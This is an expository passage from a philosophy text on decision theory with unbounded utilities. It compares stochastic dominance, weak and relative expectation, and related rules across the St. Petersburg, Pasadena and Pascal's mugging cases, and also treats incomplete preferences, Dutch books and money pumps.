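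Altadena still dominates Pasadena, because it pays 1 unit more whatever happens. But Pasadena can pay more or less than any sure amount, so dominance gives no verdict between the two. It even allows an agent to choose a sure loss of a million units over playing Pasadena, because the game has about a 1 in 50 million chance of a larger loss.

The rule fails just as easily with St. Petersburg tickets. Suppose an altered ticket pays 1 unit less if the first toss lands heads and 1,000 units more if the first heads comes on the second toss. Most people would consider this a big improvement. But the original ticket is certain to pay at least 2, while the altered one has only an even chance of that, so dominance gives no verdict.

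### Weak and relative expectations

Easwaran proposes to value a gamble by its average payoff over many plays. A gamble has weak expectation v if, for any margin however small, the probability that the average payoff over n plays lies within that margin of v approaches 1 as n grows. Pasadena has a weak expectation of about 0.69, the same as the sum in order of tosses, and Altadena's is 1 higher. With enough plays, someone who pays 0.70 per game of Pasadena will very probably end up behind, and someone who pays 0.68 will very probably end up ahead. The ordinary, or strong, expectation would require the running average to converge with probability 1. In Pasadena it never converges, because extreme payoffs keep moving it far from 0.69, though less and less often.

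Vallentyne and Lauwers give a test for whether a gamble has a finite weak expectation. As x grows, the chance of a payoff larger than x in size, multiplied by x, must shrink to zero, and the expected payoff with those payoffs set to zero must approach a limit. In the Pasadena game, the chance of a payoff larger than 2ⁿ/n in size is 1/2ⁿ, so the product is 1/n, which shrinks to zero. In the St. Petersburg game, the chance of winning more than 2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ, so the product stays at 1 and the ticket has no finite weak expectation. Calling its value infinite would make it tie with the improved ticket again.

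It is also unclear why an agent who will play only once should care about the average over an endless series of plays. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory does not give each option a value of its own. It takes the difference between two options in each state, weights it by the probability of the state, and adds up the results:

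Σ P(s) × [U(A, s) − U(B, s)].

If the total is positive, A is better. When the same coin decides both options, the improved St. Petersburg ticket is better than the original by exactly 1, and Altadena is better than Pasadena by the same amount. The altered ticket that dominance could not rank is better by ¼ × 1,000 − ½ × 1 = 249.5. But comparing Pasadena with a sure 0 gives the Pasadena series itself, which has no definite sum. The theory also fails when different coins decide the two options, because the differences in favor of each option then add up to infinity.

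| Comparison | Stochastic dominance | Weak expectation (finite) | Relative expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket or a sure 100 | No verdict | Undefined | Ticket |
| Ticket plus 1 or ticket, same coin | Ticket plus 1 | Undefined | Ticket plus 1 |
| Ticket plus 1 or ticket, different coins | Ticket plus 1 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Altadena or Pasadena, same coin | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
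| Altadena or Pasadena, different coins | Altadena | Altadena | Undefined |
| Pasadena or a sure 0 | No verdict | Pasadena | Undefined |

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine and extend the two proposals, and accept that some options remain incomparable. For example, when the options being compared use separate coins, taking the weak expectation of the difference ranks Altadena above Pasadena but cannot rank the improved St. Petersburg ticket above the original.

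Neither proposal protects an agent from the mugger. His offer in the running example has a finite expectation, and both proposals rank options by expected value when the expectations are finite. Under relative expectation, the agent must also give up any sure amount for a St. Petersburg ticket. Dominance permits an agent to refuse where it gives no verdict, and an agent who adopts either proposal to fill those gaps loses that permission.

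### A ticket worth more than every prize

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) ask what a St. Petersburg ticket is worth to Lin, who values money linearly and respects dominance. If the organizers cancelled every prize that takes more than n tosses, the ticket would have an expected value of n. The full ticket dominates this shortened one, so for every n, it is worth more than n to her. But it is not worth an infinite amount, because it is certain to pay a finite sum, and anything better than every finite sum dominates it. Lin therefore cannot name a fair price. More exotic numbers do not help, because whatever value a theory gave the ticket, a sure outcome with that value would be better or worse than the ticket.

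As with the reckless agent's gamble in the last section, Lin would prefer a fresh ticket to whatever her own turned out to pay, and a trader could exploit this. Russell and Isaacs conclude that her preferences violate the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose an agent divides the possibilities into a list, which may be infinite. If one option is at least as good as another given each item on the list, and better given some item, the principle requires the agent to prefer the first option overall. Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle requires the same for finite lists. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting Savage's principle apply equally to infinite lists. Even someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything that might be outside.

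They require only Limitedness, which is weaker than bounded utility. It forbids an endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a common baseline. This rules out a mugger who can always double his promise, but it allows infinite values. Maggie, for example, thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. Her preferences satisfy Limitedness because the aquarium is the best outcome she can have, so no sequence of prospects can keep doubling in value forever. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, represents preferences of this kind with sequences of bounded numbers, ordered like words in a dictionary. An agent like Maggie can resist ever larger finite promises and still accept Pascal's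 wager.

Russell and Isaacs also assume that the agent can compare any two options, which someone who follows dominance alone doesn't have to do. On its own, the ticket does not dominate any prize above 2, so this agent need not prefer it to the prizes it pays, and Lin's conflict does not arise.

### Three tickets with the same prospect

Stochastic dominance has its own difficulty with unbounded payoffs. The tickets in the table depend on the same two coins as Russell's example against separability, and n is the number of tosses needed to get the first heads.

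| | Bonus coin heads | Bonus coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |
| Ticket B | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |
| Ticket C | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| Average of A and B | 2ⁿ + 1 | 2ⁿ + 1 |

Suppose tickets A, B and C each have the St. Petersburg prospect, paying 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time, and so on. Suppose also that the average of A's and B's payoffs is always 1 unit more than C's payoff. Then a ticket that pays this average stochastically dominates all three, since they have the same prospect. This is strange, because the average of two equally good tickets should not be better than both. If A and B had the same finite expectation, their average would have that expectation too, so it could not dominate either.

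Lauwers and Vallentyne raise a case of this kind against stochastic dominance. Tarsney's general argument for the rule, in *Exceeding Expectations*, still applies, because the average is at least as likely as ticket A to pay any given amount or more. The result is paradoxical only if each ticket has a value and the value of the average must lie between the values of A and B. The dominance-only theory does not assign tickets such values, so it can accept this odd-looking result.

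Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, whose result Russell adapted, drew a broader conclusion from tickets A, B and C, which all have the same prospect. A and B together always pay 2 units more than twice the payoff of C. If tickets with the same prospect are equally good, and exchanging part of a package for something equally good doesn't change the package's value, then A and B together should be exactly as good as two copies of C, even though they pay more in every state. Russell and Isaacs note that this result casts doubt on the common assumption that only the probabilities of outcomes matter.

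An agent who drops that assumption can keep statewise dominance but loses the argument from it to stochastic dominance. A defender of the stochastic rule can instead deny that exchanging equally good parts of a package is always harmless. This seems reasonable, because a package's possible payoffs depend on how its parts are correlated as well as on the prospect of each. But the agent then cannot value a collection of tickets by valuing them one at a time.

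### Christiano's impossibility results

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, does not assume that the agent has a utility function. He starts with a relation "worse than", written <, between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. He then proves that no such relation can have all three of these properties:

- **Antisymmetry:** A < B and B < A are never both true.
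- **Unbounded Utilities:** There is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless sequence X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, … in which each outcome is worse than an even chance of the next one, with X₀ otherwise. X₀ is also worse than an even chance of X₁, with X₀ otherwise.
- **Dominance:** If A₀ < B₀, A₁ < B₁, and so on without end, then any mixture of the A lotteries is worse than the mixture of the B lotteries with the same probabilities.

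The proof uses one lottery:

X∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + ¹⁄₁₆X₄ + ….

Suppose we replace X₀ in the lottery X∞ with an even chance of X₀ or X₁, replace X₁ with an even chance of X₀ or X₂, and continue down the list. Every replacement is an improvement, so by Christiano's Dominance the new lottery is better than X∞. But in the new lottery, X₀ has probability ¼ + ⅛ + ¹⁄₁₆ + … = ½, X₁ has probability ¼, X₂ has probability ⅛, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in X∞, so X∞ would have to be better than itself.

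Christiano's Dominance therefore differs from statewise dominance. The statewise rule compares payoffs in each state, and no option can have a higher payoff than itself. Christiano's rule compares the parts of a probabilistic mixture, using whatever preferences the agent has between those parts. It can rank an even chance of X₂ above a sure X₁, although the agent ends up with less half the time. It is close to the principle that Lin violates, under which preferences about infinitely many parts also determine a preference about the whole.

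Allowing outcomes to be unboundedly bad as well as good makes the conflict worse. Under the assumption Christiano calls Symmetric Unbounded Utilities, the outcomes X₁, X₋₂, X₄, X₋₈, … alternate between good and bad relative to X₀, and each is more than twice as important as the one before. He also weakens the rule about mixtures to Weak Dominance, which requires a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome X to be better than X, and likewise for worse. He proves that no relation satisfies Antisymmetry, Symmetric Unbounded Utilities and Weak Dominance together.

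The lottery in this proof gives X₁ with probability ½, X₋₂ with probability ¼, X₄ with probability ⅛, and so on. If we pair each good outcome with the bad one after it, every pair is worse than X₀, so the whole lottery is worse than X₀. If we instead set X₁ aside and pair each bad outcome with the good one after it, X₁ and all of these pairs are better than X₀, so the same lottery is better than X₀.

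Christiano's remaining result replaces Weak Dominance with the principle that a mixture is exactly as good as X if every lottery in it is exactly as good as X. He shows that this principle is incompatible with the following three assumptions taken together.

- **Transitivity:** The relation "at most as good as" is transitive.
- **Intermediate Mixtures:** If A is worse than B, an even chance of the two is better than A and worse than B.
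- **Continuous Symmetric Unbounded Utilities:** There is an alternating sequence of lotteries in which each is exactly twice as important as the one before, so that each exactly offsets its predecessor at half the probability.

When payoffs are unbounded, the result of an expected value calculation can depend on how the agent groups the terms. For example, payoffs of 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛, ¹⁄₁₆ and so on, give the series ½ − ½ + ½ − ½ + …. Pairing the terms from the start gives 0, but setting the first term aside and pairing the rest gives ½.

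Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to reject unbounded utilities, but he doubts that people can simply choose not to care about extreme outcomes. He suggests that anyone who does care about them should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. A commenter on his post proposes the less drastic solution of denying that an agent's probabilities can always form infinite mixtures. Christiano replies that his actual beliefs about the number of happy people already seem to diverge like the St. Petersburg game. De Blanc's theorem gives this reply some support, since an agent who assigns some probability to every computable environment has such beliefs even if no one offers a St. Petersburg gamble.

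Someone who follows dominance alone avoids the contradiction in another way. Let A < B mean that B stochastically dominates A. Antisymmetry then holds, and so do Christiano's Dominance and Weak Dominance, because mixing dominated lotteries produces a dominated mixture. Only the assumptions about unbounded utility fail. A sure X₁ gives a better chance of getting at least X₁ than an even chance of X₂, so the agent never has to rank the sure X₁ lower, however good X₂ is. Background uncertainty can make an even chance of a larger prize dominate a sure smaller one, but it doesn't produce an endless sequence of such rankings. With a Laplace background of scale b, this dominance is possible only if the sure prize is below about 0.69 × b.

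## Probabilities and payoffs that cannot be compared

So far, the agent has had an exact probability that the mugger is honest and a complete ranking of payoffs. *Exceeding Expectations* assumes precise probabilities throughout and represents payoffs as real numbers for most of its argument. Real people often have neither precise probabilities nor a complete ranking of payoffs. Nobody has the evidence to choose between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹³ as the chance that a stranger has magic powers, and many people cannot say whether one good life is better than, worse than or exactly as good as a very different one. Stochastic dominance compares the chances of reaching each payoff level, so it is less informative when the probabilities or payoffs are hard to compare.

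### A range of probabilities

An agent has imprecise probabilities when representing their beliefs requires a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Suppose that for every p from 0 to 10⁻¹², some function in the set assigns probability p to the mugger being honest. In the running example, the expected gain from paying is 10¹⁵ × p − 5, which ranges from −5 to 995 units across the set. The agent therefore has no single expected utility to maximize.

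We can still define dominance for a set of probability functions by saying that one option dominates another if it stochastically dominates the other under every function in the set. As before, refusing dominates when p is 0, and neither option dominates when p is above 0. Neither option therefore dominates under the whole set, so dominance rules out neither.

The agent could apply expected utility just as cautiously, rejecting an option only if every function in the set gives the alternative a higher expected utility. Under this rule, too, the agent may refuse when the range starts at 0, however much the mugger promises. The table shows what happens when the lowest probability is above 0.

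| Range of p | Prize | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain | Every expectation favours paying? | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁵ | −5 | 995 | No | No verdict |
| 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁵ | −4.99999 | 995 | No | No verdict |
| 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹² | 10²¹ | 5 | 999,999,995 | Yes | No verdict |

If the probability of receiving the prize is at least 10⁻²⁰, paying has the higher expected value at every probability in the range whenever the prize exceeds 5 × 10²⁰ units. Dominance still gives no verdict, however large the prize is.

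An agent can have a lower limit of 0 without treating the mugger's honesty as impossible. The set could include every probability above 0 and up to 10⁻¹². For each of these probabilities, some finite prize is large enough to favour paying, but no finite prize is large enough for all of them. The drawback is that evidence may never change the agent's verdict. Suppose the mugger performs a feat that is a million times more likely if he is honest. This raises the top of the range to about one in a million, but the range still includes probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, so the agent may go on refusing however many such feats the mugger performs.

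Imprecise probabilities also weaken the requirement to pay that background uncertainty creates. With a Laplace background of scale 10¹⁸, an agent who puts p at exactly 10⁻¹² must pay the 5 units. If the agent's range for p starts at 0, paying does not dominate under every probability function in the range, so the agent may refuse at any price.

Uncertainty about the background has a similar effect. Tarsney recommends averaging the possible background distributions, which lets those with the heaviest tails determine whether paying dominates. If an agent instead keeps them as a set, and even one is a normal distribution, paying never dominates under the whole set unless the mugger is certain to deliver. But this agent also loses useful verdicts, such as the requirement to accept a gamble with even odds of saving two lives or causing one death.

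### Two offers and an extra unit

Imprecise probabilities can also make it hard to choose between offers. Suppose two muggers each ask for 5 units and promise 10¹⁵. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second muggers, respectively, are honest. The agent's set includes every combination of p and q with both between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹². The agent therefore considers neither mugger more likely to be honest, but does not consider them equally likely either.

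If the two muggers were equally likely to be honest, a small improvement to one offer would settle the choice. Suppose the second mugger gives back 1 unit whether or not he delivers the prize.

| Payoff level | First offer | Second offer with 1 unit back |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 | p | 1 |
| 10¹⁵ − 5 | p | q |
| 10¹⁵ − 4 | 0 | q |

The second offer dominates if q is at least as high as p. But if p is higher, the first offer gives a higher chance of a payoff of at least 10¹⁵ − 5, so dominance gives no verdict. The set includes functions of both kinds, so the extra unit does not produce dominance under all of them. Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening.

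A large enough refund would let an agent who looks for agreement among expected utilities reach a verdict. With the 1-unit refund, the second offer's expected advantage ranges from −899 to 901 units, so a refund of more than 900 units would make the advantage positive under every function. For the second offer to dominate, the refund would have to be 10¹⁵ units, the whole prize.

Dominance also depends on how the probabilities vary together. The research project discussed earlier had twice the mugger's chance of producing the same prize. If every probability function in the set preserves that ratio, the project still dominates, even if the two ranges overlap. But the evidence about the project has little to do with the evidence about the mugger. An agent who is very unsure of both may have no reason to exclude functions on which the mugger has the better chance.

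### Opaque sweetening

Payoffs can be just as insensitive to sweetening. In an example from Bales, Cohen and Handfield's *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, a flood threatens your mother and an avalanche threatens your father. You can save only one of them, and you have no preference about which. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims. This slightly improves the outcome in which your mother dies, but it hardly settles whom to save. If the two outcomes had been equally good, any improvement to one would have broken the tie. The outcomes are therefore incomparable for you, and your preferences are incomplete, which can make you vulnerable to money pumps.

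Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) describes preferences with this structure. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* uses two vacations to illustrate Hare's puzzle about them, known as opaque sweetening. A fair coin determines which of two closed boxes contains a voucher for a ski trip and which contains one for a beach trip. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box. The agent cannot compare the trips, even with $20 added to one of them.

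| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Ski trip + $20 | Beach trip + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach trip | Ski trip |

The larger box gives the same chance of each trip, plus $20, so it stochastically dominates the regular box. But whichever way the coin landed, the agent does not prefer the contents of the larger box to those of the regular one. Is it irrational to take the regular box?

Hare sees strong arguments on both sides. The $20 is a reason to take the larger box, and there seems to be no reason to take the other one. If there were only one box, containing one of the two vouchers, the agent would obviously have to take it with the $20 rather than without, and the chances are the same in the two-box case. But an agent who looked inside both boxes would have no preference between them, so it seems permissible to defer to that better-informed self.

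Hare leans towards requiring the larger box, based on a theory he calls prospectism. The theory considers every coherent way to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences and assigns utilities to each completed ranking. An option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of these assignments. Every assignment gives each trip a higher utility with $20 than without it, so the larger box always has the higher expected utility.

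Bader also favours the larger box. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), he argues that agents should compare gambles by stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are not comparable. State-by-state reasoning fails when the choice affects the probability of the states, as in the "either way" argument for refusing the mugger. Bader suggests that when such reasoning does work, it works because the paired outcomes are equally probable, not because they occur in the same state. If so, the agent may just as well compare the ski trip plus $20 on heads with the ski trip on tails.

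Bales and colleagues defend the opposite verdict with a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. The regular box meets this condition. They also object to simply counting the $20 as a reason. Suppose a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets one for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each box.

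| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit shop voucher + suit + $1 | Casual shop voucher + $1 |
| Left box | Casual shop voucher + suit | Suit shop voucher |

The right box gives the same chance of each voucher and of the suit as the left box, plus a sure dollar. Yet someone who strongly prefers getting both a casual voucher and a suit to any other outcome should take the left box, because only that box can yield both. This is a good objection to counting the contents separately, but it doesn't affect stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance compares whole outcomes, so the right box does not dominate the left.

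Their other objection is that prospectism depends too much on exact probabilities. If the ski voucher goes into the larger box only when a die lands on six, prospectism permits taking either box, even though the $20 is still there. In the one-box case, the agent must take the money whatever the probabilities. Stochastic dominance is just as sensitive to exact probabilities. If the coin lands heads 50.1 percent of the time, the regular box has a slightly better chance of a beach trip and the larger box no longer dominates. An agent with imprecise probabilities will rarely be able to apply the verdict.

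Doody shows that the disagreement is unavoidable. Anyone who allows such gaps in preference has to reject at least one of four principles:

1. The agent should be indifferent between options that give the same outcomes the same probabilities.
2. The agent should prefer an option that is better in every state.
3. If the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, they should prefer X to Z.
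4. If one option's outcome is never worse than another's, rationality does not require preferring the other.

These principles conflict. The first implies that the larger box without the $20 is exactly as good as the regular box. Adding the $20 makes it better in every state, so by the second and third principles the agent must prefer it to the regular box. But under the fourth, the agent need not prefer it. Hare and Bader therefore have to reject the fourth principle, and Bales and colleagues have to reject the first. Doody thinks neither side can simply appeal to how plausible its principle sounds, because the best argument for each is also an argument against the other.

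### Francis and Gustafsson's defence of stochastic dominance

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, try to settle the dispute in favour of the larger box. They first question the appeal to a better-informed self. Suppose an agent must choose between a bet that wins a prize if a fair coin lands heads and a bet that wins the same prize if it lands tails. The agent should be indifferent now, despite knowing that they will prefer one bet once they see the coin. So it is not always right to adopt an attitude just because you know you would have it with full information. Someone who defers to the informed self only when that self lacks a preference needs to explain why lacking a preference is special.

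They also argue that an agent can lack a preference between two outcomes and still have reasons on each side. For example, you might be unable to rank a career as a lawyer, which pays better, against one as a poet, which is more fulfilling.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No sweetening | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetening | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

The sweetened option offers more fulfilment than the unsweetened one on heads and less on tails, by the same amount. The difference in pay between the careers also cancels out, leaving only the extra dollar. So although you have no preference between the outcomes in either state, the things you care about, taken together, favour the sweetened option.

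Their direct argument starts from outcomes that are easy to compare. An apple is better than poison in every respect, so an agent should not care whether a fair coin yields the apple on heads and the poison on tails, or the other way round. The same is true of an orange and poison. The argument then uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
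| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Gambles 1 and 2 both give an orange in state 2, so by the Sure-Thing Principle the agent can ignore that state. The remaining outcomes are an apple and poison in swapped positions, so the agent should be indifferent between the two gambles. The next two steps only swap an orange with poison and then poison with an apple. By transitivity, the agent should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give poison in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state too. This leaves an apple and an orange in swapped positions, and the agent must be indifferent to the swap even if it has no preference between the fruits.

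The two vacations work the same way. Swapping them between heads and tails makes no difference, and adding $20 to both is an improvement, so the larger box is better.

A critic could say that the first step assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the step concerns only outcomes the agent can fully compare, and that rejecting it would require giving up nearly all reasoning by probabilities. They admit that transitivity is less compelling once we allow gaps in preference, but still find it more compelling than the rival principle. This seems right to a defender of the dominance-only theory, who can accept both of the argument's main premises because stochastic dominance is transitive and a state in which two gambles have the same outcome adds equally to both sides of every comparison.

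Competitiveness alone does not permit an agent to refuse an ordinary mugger, because refusing is worse if he is honest. Bales and colleagues also find attractive a stronger principle that an agent with both competitive and uncompetitive options must choose a competitive one. Suppose the mugger promises a magnificent symphony in another galaxy, which the agent cannot compare with 5 units. If he is honest, neither outcome is better, and if he is lying, refusing is 5 units better. Only refusing is competitive, so the stronger principle requires it, while stochastic dominance gives no verdict.

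This rule would forbid paying, but it has a serious flaw. Suppose an agent cannot compare B with either A or A+, a slightly better version of A. Francis and Gustafsson consider three gambles.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

In a choice between the first two, the first is better in state 1 and neither is better in the other states, so the rule requires the first. For the same reason, it requires the second over the third and the third over the first. These preferences are circular, although all three gambles have the same prospect. The mugger can also easily get around the rule by promising something that the agent does consider better than 5 units.

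### Repairing the definition of stochastic dominance

The usual definition of stochastic dominance needs to change when payoffs are incomparable. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, gives the example of Inga, who wants good coffee and a relaxed place to write. She cannot compare having only the coffee with having only the relaxed atmosphere. The Percolator offers both, but has a one-in-three chance of being closed, which would ruin most of her day. Quixote's is equally likely to offer both, only the coffee, or only the atmosphere.

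| What Inga gets | Percolator | Quixote's |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| At least good coffee | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| At least a relaxed atmosphere | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| At least one of the two | 2/3 | 1 |

The usual definition compares only the chances of doing at least as well as each particular outcome, so it omits the last row. Under this definition the Percolator dominates, even though it is the only café that might leave Inga with neither. If finding the café closed is bad enough, Quixote's is clearly better.

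The same flaw could force an agent to accept a Pascal-type offer. Suppose refusing leads to one of a trillion equally likely good lives, no two of which the agent can compare. Paying gives a 10⁻¹² chance of a life better than all of them, and misery otherwise. For each good life, both options have a 10⁻¹² chance of producing a life at least as good. Only paying can produce the best life, so paying dominates refusing on the usual definition.

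Russell repairs the definition by comparing the chances of sets of outcomes, where a set that contains an outcome also contains everything at least as good. In the trillion-lives example, one such set contains all the good lives and the best one. Refusing is certain to produce a member of that set, while paying has only a 10⁻¹² chance of doing so, so paying no longer dominates. The two definitions agree when payoffs are real numbers. The repair also leaves the vacation case unchanged, because any such set that contains a trip also contains the same trip with $20.

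(Russell also describes a choice between certain heaven and certain hell, each with uncountably many circles. The probabilities are such that both options have the same chance of doing at least as well as any particular circle. The usual definition treats the two as tied, but the repaired one does not, because it also considers the set of all heavenly outcomes.)

### A spinner that conflicts with dominance

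Dominance can also conflict with symmetry. In *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, Pruss imagines a spinner that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a circle. Marks start at 0 degrees and continue indefinitely around the circle every x degrees, where x is an irrational number, so no two marks fall on the same point. One bet pays $1 if the spinner stops on any mark (0, x, 2x, 3x and so on). A second bet pays $1 on every mark except the one at 0.

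Rotating the whole set of marks by x degrees moves each mark to the next one and leaves nothing at 0, so the rotated set is a proper part of the original. The first bet statewise dominates the second because it pays everywhere the second does and also at 0. But the two bets differ only in where the zero on the dial is, which should not matter if the spinner is uniform. Statewise dominance therefore requires preferring the first bet, while symmetry requires indifference.

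Stochastic dominance gives the same verdict as symmetry here. The marks form a list of single points with total length zero, so each bet has probability 0 of paying and their prospects are the same. The argument from statewise to stochastic dominance relies on the assumption that only prospects matter, but here that assumption contradicts the statewise rule. Pruss does not find this problem very impressive, since an agent could reasonably ignore outcomes with probability 0.

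The two rules also give different results when a mugger's prize depends on the spinner stopping at exactly 0. If he charges 5 units, an agent who pays will lose them with probability 1, so refusing stochastically dominates paying, however large the prize. Statewise dominance gives no verdict, because paying is better if the spinner stops at 0. An agent could give each point an infinitesimal probability, greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Stochastic dominance would then give no verdict either, but the full set of marks would be more probable than its own rotation, which violates the symmetry.

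Pruss gives a harder case in which the rotated bet pays more wherever the spinner stops. Two points belong to the same group if some whole number of x-degree steps leads from one to the other. By the Axiom of Choice, a standard principle of set theory, some set contains exactly one point from each group. Each point's number is how many steps it is from the chosen point in its group, with backward steps counted as negative. The bet pays more for higher numbers but never more than a fixed cap. Rotating by x degrees raises every point's number by 1, so the payoff rises everywhere, and ignoring events with probability 0 no longer removes the conflict.

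Stochastic dominance cannot compare these two bets because the probabilities it needs do not exist. The sets of points that determine the payoffs are too irregular to have a length in the usual sense. Pruss suggests restricting dominance to bets that someone could actually carry out. For bounded bets whose payoffs have well-defined probabilities, ranking by expected payoff satisfies both strict dominance and symmetry. A mugger with magic powers might claim that he could run the irregular bet. But the only known way to make the required choices involves completing infinitely many tasks in a finite time, and Pruss doubts that this is possible.

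## Sequences of offers that end in loss

A mugger can make several offers in a row. The dominance-only theory permits an agent to accept or refuse most Pascal-type offers, and choices that are each permitted can add up to a loss. How well dominance protects the agent depends on whether the agent compares single choices or whole plans.

### Two bets on the same event

Suppose a bookmaker sells two bets on some event E, such as rain tomorrow. Each costs 6 units. The first pays 10 if E happens, and the second pays 10 if it doesn't.

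| | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take neither bet | 0 | 0 |
| Take the first only | 4 | −6 |
| Take the second only | −6 | 4 |
| Take both | −2 | −2 |

Declining the first bet does not dominate taking it, because the bet might win 4 units. The same is true of the second. An agent who compares each bet only with declining it may therefore take both and lose 2 units whatever the weather.

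Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the standard examples, in which the victim's betting odds break the laws of probability, but here the agent's probabilities can be consistent. Someone who maximizes expected utility on a linear scale would buy the first bet only if E were at least 60 percent likely and the second only if E were at most 40 percent likely, so they would never buy both. The dominance-only agent can buy both because dominance reasoning involves no comparison of a bet's price with its chance of winning.

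An agent who chooses among all four rows of the table at once must reject taking both bets, because taking neither statewise dominates it. But the bookmaker can wait until he has sold the first bet before he mentions the second. The agent then chooses between a gamble on 4 or −6 and a sure −2. The second bet now works like insurance, and neither option dominates the other. To avoid the loss, the agent has to anticipate the second offer or let the sure 0 it gave up affect the choice.

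(Background uncertainty also blocks this trick. The bets lose 2 units between them, so at least one has an expected loss of 1 or more. With an independent Laplace background of scale 25 or above, declining that bet stochastically dominates taking it.)

### A thousand muggers

Comparing whole packages doesn't help when the loss is only almost certain. Suppose 1,000 muggers each ask for 5 units and promise 10¹⁵, and each has an independent 10⁻¹² chance of being honest. All of them are lying with probability (1 − 10⁻¹²)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 − 10⁻⁹, in which case an agent who pays everyone loses 5,000 units.

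Even so, no other plan dominates paying everyone. Refusing everyone guarantees 0, so it dominates any plan that is sure to lose. Paying everyone almost certainly loses 5,000, but it has about a one-in-a-billion chance of yielding at least 10¹⁵ − 5,000. Paying only some of the muggers doesn't dominate paying them all, since only an agent who pays all 1,000 can collect all 1,000 prizes. Background uncertainty cannot make refusal dominate, because refusing has the lower expected value.

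The table shows what happens as the number of muggers grows.

| Muggers paid | Total cost | Chance that at least one is honest | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10⁻¹² | 995 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | about 10⁻⁹ | 995,000 |
| 1 billion | 5 billion | about 0.001 | 995 billion |
| 5 trillion | 25 trillion | about 0.993 | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |

In the last row, a single prize more than covers the total cost, so the agent will probably come out ahead. Zhao uses this kind of fact to defend maximizing expected value in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. In one of Zhao's examples, an official responding to a disease can choose either an even chance of saving 1,000 people or a guarantee of saving 400. Many people would take the guarantee if they faced the choice once. But over 100 such choices, always taking the risk has only about a 3 percent chance of failing to save more people in total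 than always taking the guarantee. Zhao argues that all but extraordinarily risk-averse agents would prefer the higher expected value throughout a long enough series, and that this preference should guide each choice in it.

A long enough series of muggers would take far longer than a lifetime to meet. Meeting 5 trillion, at one per second, would take about 160,000 years. Zhao also counts decisions that people make collectively, and if 8 billion people each paid 1,000 muggers, someone would very probably win. But this is only likely if the muggers are independent. If their claims all depend on whether magic powers exist, they may all be honest or all be lying, and paying more of them would barely raise the chance of winning anything.

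### Swapping a sure 5 for a sure 4

A money pump is a series of trades, each allowed by an agent's preferences, that leaves the agent worse off than if it had made none. The dominance-only theory allows one with just two trades. Suppose the agent has a sure 5 units, and a trader offers to swap them for a gamble with a 10⁻¹² chance of 10¹⁵ units and nothing otherwise. Neither option dominates the other, so the agent may accept. The trader then offers a sure 4 units for the gamble. Again neither option dominates, so the agent may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with 4 units instead of the 5 it started with.

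The loss can be much larger. The agent could start with a sure trillion units, swap them for the same long shot, and then swap that for a sure 1 unit. Dominance permits both swaps with a Laplace background of scale 10⁹. With a wide enough background, the long shot would dominate the sure unit, which would rule out the second swap.

Gustafsson (2022) examines this structure in *Money-Pump Arguments* as part of a case that rational agents can compare every pair of options. He grants that the pump does not force anyone to lose, because the agent may keep the long shot after the first swap. The trader has then merely exchanged one thing for another, which makes the pump a poor scheme for an ordinary trader. But a lying mugger gives up nothing when he trades away the long shot, so he gains 5 units if the agent stops after the first swap and 1 unit if the agent makes both.

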